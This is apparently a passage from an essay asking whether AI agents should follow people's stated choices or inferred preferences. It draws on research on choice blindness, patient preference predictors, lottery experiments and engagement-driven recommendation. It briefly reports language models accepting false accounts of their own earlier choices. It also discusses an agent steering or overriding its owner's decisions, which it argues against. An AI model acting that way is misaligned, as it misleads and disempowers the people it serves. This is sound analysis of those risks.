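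Enoch does not claim that sovereignty always takes priority, and he finds it unclear whether a doctor's reason to save the Christian Scientist's life outweighs the reason to respect her refusal. He also leaves open whether sovereignty is valuable in itself or only because people who have the last word usually end up living by their own commitments. This matters a great deal for premise 4, because if sovereignty is only a means, a machine that knew people's commitments well enough could make it unnecessary. His examples suggest that it is more than a means. He says, for instance, that a dictatorship in line with all its subjects' deep commitments would still be a dictatorship.

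### Knowing what one is choosing

Levy later defended a role for consciousness. *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (Caruso, 2015) summarises Levy's 2014 book, which argues that people are morally responsible for an action only if they are conscious of some of the facts that make it morally significant. A cook who puts poison in the soup, believing it is salt, is not responsible for murder. Levy's thesis is consistent with the regress argument because it concerns what a person is aware of, not whether awareness started the decision.

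For her answer to count fully as a decision about the bill, the owner therefore has to know that it concerns the roofer, that the amount is $900, and that "approve" will send the money. She can know all this even if her brain began leaning towards refusal before she was aware of that leaning.

People can make a conscious choice and still fail the requirement. Scanlon describes someone who is rushing to finish a project when a demand to install a software update fills the screen with terms and conditions. The person clicks "Agree" without reading them. The click is conscious, but the person doesn't know what they have agreed to. Quick answers to an AI agent's permission prompts have the same weakness, even if every click begins consciously.

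Ignorance undermines approvals more than refusals. An owner who approves a payment she has not understood may not have given the agent valid permission. If she refuses without understanding, an agent that needs permission still lacks it. Enoch's discussion of sex supports this distinction. He thinks a refusal settles the matter even if it came from a desire the person does not endorse, but a superficial "yes" is often not enough.

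Consciousness might also matter by allowing people to care about what they choose. *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience* (Feltz, Missal and Sims, 2020) describes a study in which Eddy Nahmias and two colleagues asked people when robots would have free will. The researchers hypothesized that freedom and responsibility require an agent to care about its choices and their consequences, and that caring requires the capacity to feel emotion. The answers tentatively supported this. The study is about what people believe, so it cannot show that they are right. But even if they are, the owner meets this requirement, since she can care about her roof long before and after any particular decision.

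### If nobody has free will

Some philosophers and scientists deny free will without relying on Libet's timings. Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso argue that nobody has the kind of control needed to truly deserve blame or praise. The biologist Robert Sapolsky reaches a similar conclusion in *Determined* (2023), which traces behaviour back through hormones, upbringing and evolution. If they are right, the owner deserves neither credit for a wise refusal nor blame for a foolish one.

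It does not follow that others may ignore her. Desert concerns what people should get because of what they did, while consent concerns what others may do to them. An unwanted operation would still hurt and frighten a patient who lacked free will, and take away her control of her body. Most arguments for informed consent, such as protection and the prevention of abuse, still hold without free will. Enoch also separates the value of autonomy from the debate over free will. He thinks we cannot rule out from the start that people live autonomous lives even if free will and moral responsibility are illusions.

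Caruso's proposal for criminal justice depends on this separation. He compares dangerous offenders to people with an infectious disease, whom a state may quarantine to protect others even though they have done nothing to deserve it. Under his proposal, the state should restrict offenders no more than safety requires. That limit makes sense only if liberty matters even for people who lack free will.

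Scepticism does threaten one use of choices, which is to shift burdens onto the chooser. Suppose the owner holds back the $900 and the roofer adds a late fee. Many people would say she has no complaint, because she chose to wait. Scanlon discusses a similar issue in connection with the philosopher John Rawls, who noted that even people's willingness to make an effort depends largely on their family and upbringing. One natural reading is that nobody's poverty is justified by their lack of effort. Scanlon thinks this reading is mistaken, and objects that the argument would prove too much, since every choice has causes like these. A sceptic can still support charging the owner the fee to encourage prompt payment, but cannot say that she deserves it.

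The sceptic's view gives the AI agent no special right to decide either. Her earlier quick payments had causes, just as her refusal did, and on the early-decision account they also began unconsciously. If her refusal has no authority because it began unconsciously, the agent cannot get authority from wishes it infers from her past behaviour.

### Software that predicts what a patient would choose

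When a patient cannot choose, for example because a stroke has left them in a coma, a surrogate decides about treatment. The surrogate is usually a close relative, and in many countries should choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the answer should govern treatment. Software might answer the factual question better than relatives do.

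#### How accurate are the predictions?

Researchers usually test surrogates with hypothetical situations. Patients who can still decide say which treatments they would want, and their surrogates separately guess the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired responses. More than 90 per cent of the situations involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) takes its figure of 68 per cent for surrogates' accuracy from this review, by Shalowitz and colleagues in 2006.

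*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports that surrogates' accuracy in studies of dementia and similar conditions ranged from 33 to 100 per cent, with a median of 71. Surrogates may also project their own views onto the patient. In a study reported in Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026), surrogates' own values seemed to contribute to what they recommended for patients with dementia.

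Annette Rid and David Wendler made the first formal proposal for a patient preference predictor in 2014, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Their program would use surveys to work out what people of a given age, sex, religion and so on tend to want. Critics objected that this treats a patient as a typical member of a group. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed a language model trained further on material from the individual patient, such as emails, health records and interviews.

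The Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes simpler models, trained on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland, that predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third added details of personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6 per cent.

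Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) note with some amusement in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that two of the people behind this predictor, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had earlier criticised the proposal for a personalised language model. Earp and colleagues had not yet completed and tested a detailed prototype of their own, but they cite a study, not about medical decisions, in which a language model personalised with interviews predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85 per cent accuracy.

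An accuracy of 70.6 per cent means about 29 wrong answers in every 100, on a question of life and death. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people wanted resuscitation, since a program that always gave the more common answer might do about as well. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance, but the 68 per cent figure contradicts this if chance means a coin toss.

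Nobody can check most predictions against the patient's real decision. A patient who dies cannot confirm that the prediction was right, and one who recovers may have changed their mind because of the illness. Preferences also change without such a severe illness, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that about 30 per cent of patients change theirs unpredictably. Predictions may also be biased. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of historical mistrust, and *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* warns that software trained on such records could reproduce the disparity.

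Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that if a patient's emails and messages contain good evidence of their wishes, relatives and doctors can read it directly without a personalised predictor, and that without such evidence the program will produce plausible statements based at best on what other people want. This argument is weaker when the evidence exists but is hard to find. Earp and colleagues imagine a program that retrieves a 1990 email in which a man says that he would never want to live unable to communicate, as his friend's father did after a stroke. His relatives might never have found it among thousands of others, but once they have it, their reason comes from the email rather than the program, and they can judge it for themselves.

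#### Would a perfect prediction be enough?

Suppose software could predict every patient's decision without error. A doctor would have good reason to follow its prediction for a patient in a coma, because the patient cannot decide for herself and a correct prediction might keep the doctor from acting against her deepest commitments. The software would answer the factual question in substituted judgment, which is what the patient would choose. The moral claim, that the doctor should follow that choice, would still rest on respect for the person she was when she could decide.

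Now suppose the patient is awake and able to decide, and the software correctly predicts that she will agree to an operation. A surgeon who operates without asking her still wrongs her, even though she gets the treatment she would have chosen. Enoch mentions a similar case with lower stakes, from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil. A colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent it if you took it without asking. Even if you know exactly what your colleague would have said, you don't have permission.

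An accurate prediction of a choice is therefore evidence of what a person wants, but it lacks the authority of the choice itself. This is true whether the choice would have begun consciously or unconsciously. The surgeon's perfect software might work by reading the unconscious activity that leads to the patient's "yes", but the patient has not allowed anyone to operate until she gives her answer.

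The owner of the leaking roof is like the patient who is awake. She has answered, so the agent doesn't need to predict her answer. If the bill came due while she was under anaesthetic and she had left no instructions, her payment history would be a much better reason to pay.

People who have made decisions for incapacitated patients seem to see predictors as a source of information. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported using them. But a major theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. This is awkward for substituted judgment, because surrogates' wish to make the final decision does not show that they are entitled to make it. Surrogates also worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care.

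Some people who responded to the personalised predictor suggested using it earlier, while the patient can still decide. As Earp and colleagues describe the idea, the software would draft an advance directive, a document that sets out which treatments a person wants if they lose the ability to choose, and the person could then approve or edit the draft. A prediction would gain the authority of a choice once the person approved it. Doctors would have to follow any corrections the person made, even if the software had rated its original prediction as very likely.

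## Are stated preferences worth less if people misjudge their own reasons?

People often do not know why they made a choice, and the criticisms of Libet do not address this challenge to human choice. The evidence for it comes from psychology and does not depend on when a decision begins. It seems to support premise 4 of the argument from unconscious decisions, that a system which reads the causes of behaviour can work out what a person wants better than the person can. If the owner is wrong about why she refused to pay the roofer, her agent might reasonably question whether she really wants to refuse.

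### Explaining a choice without knowing its cause

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked whether it might have mattered, virtually everyone said no.

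Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices by picking a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job applicant's file and rate her. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. The women then said how each detail had affected their ratings, and other people who had not seen the file guessed how such details would affect a rating.

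The readers' reports and the outsiders' guesses were very similar, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Both groups were right about what affected ratings of intelligence. But for liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' reports had almost no relation to the real effects. The readers apparently knew no more about their own reasons than the outsiders did. Other psychologists later objected to the statistics, reanalysed the data and found evidence that the readers had some access to their reasoning.

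Nisbett and Wilson's original claim is narrower than its reputation suggests. They accept that people explain themselves correctly when the cause is obvious, as when someone dislikes a stranger who has just hit them. They also distinguish mental processes from their contents. People know what they are attending to and what they feel, and they know their own evaluations and plans better than an observer does. So the owner could be wrong about why she wants to hold back the $900 and still know better than anyone else whether she wants to.

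People may also know more about themselves than psychologists once assumed. In *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn combined 17 studies of the Implicit Association Test, which measures attitudes by how quickly people sort words and pictures. In all 17 studies, people accurately predicted the pattern of their own results, even though many psychologists had thought these attitudes were unconscious.

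### Swapping what people chose

Being wrong about what one chose seems more serious than being wrong about why. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead.

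Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time, and at most 26 per cent when swaps they mentioned only afterwards are included. The similarity of the two faces did not affect how often they noticed. Most people explained a choice they had not made, and independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some explanations mentioned features that only the substituted face had. Others fitted only the face the person had originally chosen, so some trace of the real choice had survived.

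Johansson and colleagues called this effect choice blindness. Researchers have since found it in people's choices of jam and tea, where participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

Few people care much which of two strangers is prettier, but Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same approach with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One statement was that the government should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the page. When participants folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions of those statements. Someone who had given the surveillance statement a 9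 now appeared to want surveillance permitted.

Participants then read out and discussed three of their answers, two of which the slip had reversed. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one reversal, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. They noticed reversals of strong opinions more often, but still missed 31 per cent of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale.

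The effect also appears when people judge the output of AI systems. Developers train language models partly on human feedback. Annotators choose the better of two responses, and a second program, called a reward model, learns from their choices to score new responses. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, gave this task to 50 people and, on four trials per person, swapped the chosen response for the other one. Participants missed 91 per cent of the swaps. One had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

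Detection rates vary considerably between tasks. In Pärnamets's survey of political attitudes, 118 people corrected 58.4 per cent of the reversed answers. Wu's annotators had just read two unfamiliar texts and could not see them side by side when they gave their reasons. People seem to lose track most easily of choices that mattered little to them.

### Does the accepted answer last?

Choice blindness would reveal little about what people want if they forgot a false answer as soon as they left the laboratory. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether false answers had a lasting effect, in two experiments with 140 and 232 people. Participants marked on a line how far they agreed with 12 political proposals. Software then moved two of their marks to the opposite side of the line, and participants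 went over four of their answers, including those two, with an experimenter. They could correct any answer, and corrected about half of the altered ones. They rated the proposals again a few minutes later and after about a week.

The table shows how often the new rating was on the opposite side from the original one:

| Original answer | Experiment 1, minutes later | Experiment 1, a week later | Experiment 2, minutes later | Experiment 2, a week later |
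|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed, and the person accepted it | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Reversed, and the person corrected it | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Left alone | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

The figures for accepted answers overstate the effect somewhat, because people mostly accepted reversals of opinions they were less sure of, and such opinions may change more easily anyway. A fairer comparison is between all the reversed answers, corrected or not, and those left alone, because the software chose at random which to reverse. On this comparison, the reversal moved opinions by about 5 points out of 100 after a week in the first experiment and 7 in the second. These changes are modest, but the participants supplied all the arguments themselves, and opinions shifted more among those who had to explain an accepted answer than among those who only had to confirm it.

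The change in preference does not always last. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) used faces in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, and Strandberg and colleagues report that the change had disappeared a week later.

### Noticing and saying nothing

Researchers usually count a swap as undetected if the participant does not mention it. But people may notice and keep quiet, perhaps to avoid embarrassing the experimenter or because they hardly care which picture they get.

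*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes two experiments, with 41 and 23 participants. Participants chose between pictures, and a computer swapped eight of each person's choices while a camera recorded their pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened after both reported and unreported swaps. The researchers concluded that people often detect a swap without reporting it.

This is a serious objection to the original interpretation, but a wider pupil shows only that the brain registered something unexpected, and the person may not have been aware of it. The researchers also asked participants to identify the swaps, but only after revealing the trick, so some may have claimed to notice more than they did.

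Social pressure evidently keeps some people from reporting swaps. In three experiments, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable (*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, 2025). An AI agent's owner can do as much harm by keeping quiet about a mistake as by missing it. If the agent misquotes her instruction and she assumes the agent must be right, it will still do the wrong thing.

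### Feeling in control

The psychologist Daniel Wegner extended the challenge from explanations to the feeling of having done something on purpose. In *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002), he argued that people infer that their thoughts cause their actions, rather than perceiving this directly. They make the inference when a thought comes just before an action and fits it, and no other cause is obvious.

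Wegner's best-known evidence is the "I Spy" experiment, which Madary (2022) describes in *The Illusion of Agency in Human–Computer Interaction*. The participant and another person moved a computer cursor together by holding a small board attached to the mouse. The screen showed many small objects, and the participant heard music and occasional words through headphones. The other person was secretly working for the researchers and sometimes stopped the cursor on an object just after the participant had heard its name, such as a swan after the word "swan". Participants tended to report that they had intended the stop. In the original 1999 paper by Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, this feeling was stronger when the word came one or five seconds before the stop than when it came thirty seconds before or one second after.

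Wegner's experiment shows that people can feel they intended something that somebody else did, but not that intentions never cause actions. An inference can be correct, as when someone sees a wet street and concludes that it has rained. The experiment was designed to mislead its participants.

Computers can create similar situations by accident. Madary argues that phones and apps are predictable and easy to use, and that these qualities can make users feel in control when they are reacting automatically to the screen. In a 2012 experiment by David Coyle, James Moore and colleagues, software helped people steer a cursor to a target. People's sense of agency, the feeling of controlling what one does, dropped only once the help passed a certain level, although the computer was already doing some of the work before then.

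Coyle and colleagues measured the sense of agency by intentional binding, the tendency to judge the interval between a voluntary action and its result as shorter than it is. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, notes that expecting the result can also produce this effect, and that binding often doesn't match people's own reports of control. Kong argues that researchers have concentrated on movements and their results and have seldom measured the feeling of having made a decision. Generative AI could influence people earlier, while they are still deciding. If an AI agent writes "Refuse, as the work looks unfinished?" and its owner taps "yes", she knows that she tapped it but may overestimate how much of the decision was hers. Kong proposes ways to test this but reports no results.

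### Do hidden influences defeat agency?

The philosopher John Doris builds a general argument from findings like these in *Talking to Our Selves* (2015). He calls a cause of someone's behaviour a defeater if the person would not accept it as a reason for the behaviour on learning of it. The position of the stockings is a defeater, because no shopper would say "I think these are better because they are on the right." The argument then runs:

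1. When a defeater produces someone's behaviour, the person is not exercising agency.
2. Experiments suggest that defeaters are common and that people rarely notice them.
3. So in any particular case, it is hard to rule out a defeater.
4. If we cannot rule one out, we are not justified in saying that the person exercised agency.

Doris thinks the argument refutes the view that agency requires accurate self-reflection, but he does not conclude that agency is an illusion. In his view, people exercise agency when their behaviour expresses their values. They often work out what those values are by explaining themselves to others, and an explanation can help someone live by their values even if it is partly false. The owner who says she won't pay for bad work may be wrong about her motives this morning, but saying it commits her to a standard she can follow next time.

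Someone who prefers the demanding picture can still reject step 1 as too broad, because a hidden influence may contribute to a choice without being its main cause. Position had a large effect in the stocking study partly because the stockings were identical, so people couldn't choose by quality. Suppose a leaking roof raises the chance that the owner refuses the bill from 10 to 90 per cent, and a conveniently placed "refuse" button raises it further to 92. The button is a defeater by Doris's definition, but the refusal is still overwhelmingly a response to the leak.

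Step 4 also sets a very high standard. We rely on witnesses unless we have a particular reason to doubt them, even though we cannot rule out every possible error in their memory. Some well-known experiments on subtle influences have failed to replicate, which makes step 2 less certain than it first seemed.

### Which mistakes damage an instruction?

Someone can be wrong about the cause of a choice, the reason for it, its content, or whether they would still accept it on reflection. The cause is whatever produced the choice, including things that could not justify it, such as the position of a button. The reason is the consideration on which the person acted. The content is what they chose. These mistakes have very different consequences for an AI agent that has received the instruction "Don't send it":

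| What the owner gets wrong | Example | What happens to the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The cause | The "refuse" button was nearer her thumb, which tipped the balance | It stands |
| The reason | She blames the leak, but refused because she dislikes the roofer | It stands, but her explanation is a poor basis for a general rule |
| The content | She thinks the bill is from the plumber | The agent does not know what she wants done about the roofer, and should check |
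| Acceptance on reflection | She would change her mind if she reread the contract | It stands until she changes it, and the agent can remind her of the contract |

A person's mistakes about the causes of, or reasons for, a choice usually don't invalidate the instruction, because the agent needs to know what to do, not why. But if the agent generalises from the owner's mistaken explanation and starts holding back payment from every tradesman whose work has a fault, it may do things she never wanted. A mistake about the cause also matters more if the agent arranged the buttons, since it could then steer her answers.

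Mistakes about content, such as choice blindness, do the most damage. But Johansson's participants pointed to the face they preferred, and nothing suggests that they pointed to the wrong one. Their mistake came later, after the experimenters gave them a false record of their choice. These experiments are therefore a reason to protect the record of what people said, not to ignore it. If an agent tells its owner "You asked me to pay the roofer" when she asked it not to, she might well agree. If it then asks her why, it might even change her mind. Showing her the original words would help to prevent this.

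Developers can also miss wrong records when they train AI systems. Wu deliberately reversed some of the choices used to train two reward models. With 10 per cent reversed, the smaller model's accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point, too little for most developers to notice. One model's average preference for the better response halved when about 16 per cent of its training choices were wrong, and the other's halved at about 33 per cent.

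Replacing human judges with AI would not necessarily solve the problem. Wu told 15 language models that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost always objected if their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When the conversation contained only their choice, four of the 15 accepted the false report significantly more often, and one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 52 per cent.

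### Is there a hidden preference to find?

Premise 4 assumes that the owner has preferences for the machine to find, perhaps through her behaviour if she does not know them herself. But in the stocking study, position affected the choices themselves, so the study is evidence against relying on behaviour at least as much as against relying on explanations. A program that learned only from those choices would infer that shoppers like whatever is on the right.

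The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic raised a deeper problem in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets like these:

- **The safer bet:** a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise a loss of $1.
- **The long shot:** an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise a loss of $1.50.

The average payoffs are almost equal:

Safer bet: (35/36 × $4) − (1/36 × $1) ≈ $3.86

Long shot: (11/36 × $16) − (25/36 × $1.50) ≈ $3.85

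Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this every time they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute this to people focusing on the amount they could win when they set a price, and on the chance of winning when they choose. A machine would therefore infer opposite preferences from people's choices and from their prices, and more data of both kinds would not show which preference was the true one.

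Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. The psychologist Nick Chater goes further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He argues that the mind has no hidden depths containing beliefs and desires, and that people improvise them, guided by what they have thought and done before. Chater compares looking for someone's hidden motives to looking for a fictional character's. If Tolstoy did not decide what Anna Karenina wanted, no research can uncover it.

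If people construct their preferences when asked, a machine might predict what the owner will say without discovering anything she already wanted. Her answer would also depend partly on how the machine put the question. But this weakens stated preferences too, because when she says "no" she cannot be reporting a wish that did not exist until she answered, though she can still be making a decision. People with no settled view about where to eat can settle the matter by choosing a restaurant, and their friends then know where to go.

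Not all preferences are improvised. Strandberg and colleagues cite a study in which people's party affiliation stayed the same over almost four decades. In their own experiments, at least 83 per cent of the answers the researchers had not altered were still on the same side of the issue a week later, and participants were more likely to correct a reversed answer if they held the original opinion strongly and confidently. Chater's theory can allow for some of this stability, since someone who improvises repeatedly from the same past will often produce the same answer.

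Even preferences that are partly arbitrary can have a stable order. *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences* (2020), a lecture by the economist Schilbach, covers Nisbett and Wilson's work alongside an experiment by Dan Ariely and two colleagues. The experimenters asked students whether they would buy various products at a price made from the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with high numbers offered 57 to 107 per cent more than students with low ones. But nearly all offered more for a cordless keyboard than for a trackball, whatever their number. Ariely and colleagues called this combination "coherent arbitrariness". Later experiments found much weaker effects of such irrelevant numbers, which makes people's valuations look less arbitrary.

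A machine can learn people's stable tastes, but these are often the tastes people can report most easily. Software could infer from twenty years of a woman's shopping that she likes a particular brand of tea, but she could also say so if asked.

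## Do inferred preferences show what people want better than stated ones?

A favourite tea is easy to name, but many preferences are harder to put into words. Someone may know at once which of two gambles they would take but be unable to state a rule that covers the next pair. In such cases, an AI agent might learn more by watching people choose than by asking them. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of agents built on language models, covers both approaches.

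### Predicting choices between lotteries

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two sources in an online experiment:

1. Participants chose between two lotteries 13 times. Each lottery offered cash prizes with known probabilities, and the screen also showed figures such as the average payment.
2. They wrote a prompt, meaning instructions in their own words, for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their 13 choices, and had to spend at least a minute on the prompt.
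3. They decided whether an agent acting for them should use their past choices or their prompt.
4. They made 13 new choices between similar lotteries, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the agents.

Two agents, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, then predicted the new choices, one using only the participant's 13 earlier choices and the other using only the prompt. Each participant's bonus came from a lottery that either they or an agent had picked, so they had a financial reason to write a good prompt. Ellis and Huang excluded 6 people whose prompts were useless and 23 who had pasted in text, leaving 267 participants.

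| What the agent had to go on | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The three-percentage-point advantage of choices over prompts is very unlikely to be due to luck, but it is small. Out of 13 questions, the choice-based agent got about 9.6 right, the prompt-based agent about 9.2, and an agent given no information about the person about 8.5. An agent given two past choices did as well as the prompt-based agent, provided those choices were on harder questions or on questions designed to expose inconsistencies. A standard economic model fitted to each person's 13 choices was right 75 per cent of the time, so the AI was no better at learning from choices than a much older method.

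The two agents disagreed on 25 per cent of the questions. Each question had only two options, so one agent was right whenever they disagreed. The overall gap was three points, so the choice-based agent must have been right in about 56 per cent of these disagreements and the prompt-based agent in about 44 per cent. When what people had written conflicted with what they had done, their past behaviour was only a slightly better guide than chance.

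### Why the prompts did worse

Ellis and Huang think the gap arose mainly because people struggled to put their preferences into words. Their main evidence is that prompts Claude wrote from the same 13 choices did about as well as the choices themselves, so a text can convey nearly all the useful information. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own. People wrote more about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning it, while Claude wrote more about "expected value", the average payment. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also had trouble writing good prompts. When the researchers repeated the analysis with it, its prompts scored 71 per cent, the same as people's own had with Claude.

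The gap was larger for people whose choices were harder to summarise. Suppose someone prefers $30 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $40, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of $40 to a 25 per cent chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. Under expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk, that change should not alter the person's preference, but many people switch. Ellis and Huang tested each participant for up to four such reversals. The two agents did about equally well for people with no reversals. Each additional reversal lowered the prompt-based agent's score by about 4.1 points and the choice-based agent's by 2.6. Describing such a person's choices accurately would require a complicated rule that few people would think to write.

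Participants could not reliably tell which agent represented them better. Excluding ties, 56 per cent picked the more accurate agent, which was not significantly better than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their mistakes came from wrong expectations.

The researchers also gave a single agent both the choices and the prompt. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 49 per cent. Ellis and Huang connect this difference to training, saying that Anthropic's method gives priority to users' stated goals in a way that OpenAI's does not. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

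People's general descriptions of what they value can also be too vague to guide an AI system. Chen (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of AI responses mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses. People who prioritised a quality gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it, but they did not favour responses that scored higher on measures of that quality in the text. Using personal information to predict choices improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what everyone tends to like improved it by 1.11.

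### Scoring behaviour against behaviour

In the lottery experiment, an agent scored a point when it matched what the participant chose later. The experiment therefore tested whether past choices or prompts better predicted later choices, which favours past choices if people repeat their mistakes. Suppose a woman writes "always take the higher average payment" but lets a big prize distract her in both rounds. The choice-based agent then scores higher by copying her mistake than the prompt-based agent does by following her instruction.

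For lotteries, this may not matter much, because nothing tempts people to choose a gamble they will regret the next morning, and a taste for risk is not a mistake. But it would matter a great deal for junk food or social media. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when the two sources diverge, for example because of present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. Their experiment is good evidence that people's choices predict their other choices slightly better than their prompts do, but weaker evidence about which source shows what they want.

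### Watching more and enjoying it less

A system that infers preferences from behaviour can make people worse off even if it is designed only to please them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how, using a mathematical model of someone watching videos on an online platform. The viewer has a forward-looking self, which decides whether to open the app and would like to stop when the videos are no longer worth the time, and an impulsive self, which reacts only to the latest video. If that video appeals to the impulsive self, the viewer goes on to the next one even when the forward-looking self would like to stop.

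After each video, the forward-looking self remains interested with probability *q*, and the impulsive self keeps the viewer watching with probability *p*. The average number of videos in a session is:

T = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

The first term is the number she wants to watch, and the second is the number she watches after that because she can't stop. If a wanted video is worth *v* on average, an unwanted one is worth nothing, and the time spent on any video is worth *W*, her net benefit from a session is:

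S = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

She does not open the app at all if this would be negative. The platform can measure T but not S. Suppose *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1, and the platform tries two changes:

| Version of the app | *q* | *p* | Videos watched | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9/10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Videos hold her interest for longer | 13/14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
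| Videos are harder to stop watching | 9/10 | 4/5 | 14 | 1 |

Both changes lengthen the session by four videos, so a platform that measured only session length would count them as equal successes. But one makes her better off, and the other removes most of what she gained from the app. If *p* rises to 5/6, she watches 15 videos and gains nothing. If it rises any higher, she quits. Kleinberg and his colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

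In this model, watching time is a fair guide to benefit if all the videos are worth about the same and none is very hard to stop watching. A platform could also ask people how many videos they had wanted to watch. In the table's last version, she would answer 10 on average, after watching 14.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the model cannot show how many real people resemble its viewer. But Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stayed off social media were no less happy, and some seemed happier. This would be hard to explain if time spent on a platform reliably showed how much people want to be there.

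### The inversion problem

A year later, the three researchers and Jens Ludwig made a more general argument in *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023). They describe a "smart" pantry that orders food based on what its owner eats. This works well for milk. But the owner cannot resist Doritos, and used to cope by buying only a few small bags. The bags run out quickly, so the pantry, which has learned what the owner will eat rather than what the owner wants to eat, orders bigger ones.

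An inversion problem arises when a system must infer a mental state, such as a preference, from behaviour alone. The researchers compare this to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to return, and the crew can convert that time into a distance only because they know how fast sound travels in water. Inferring preferences from behaviour likewise requires a theory of how preferences produce behaviour. More data on snacking would improve the pantry's predictions of the next snack, but would not show whether the owner will be glad to have eaten it.

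One of the paper's real examples is an audit of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues. Facebook's feed ranked posts by how likely a user was to engage with them, and placed posts from friends of another race or religion lower. When the researchers asked users how much they wanted to see the posts, users rated these about as highly as posts from friends of their own race or religion. The bias did not appear in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, and people take longer to decide whom to add. In a separate laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. This suggests that the feed had learned from quick, automatic reactions that users would not have endorsed.

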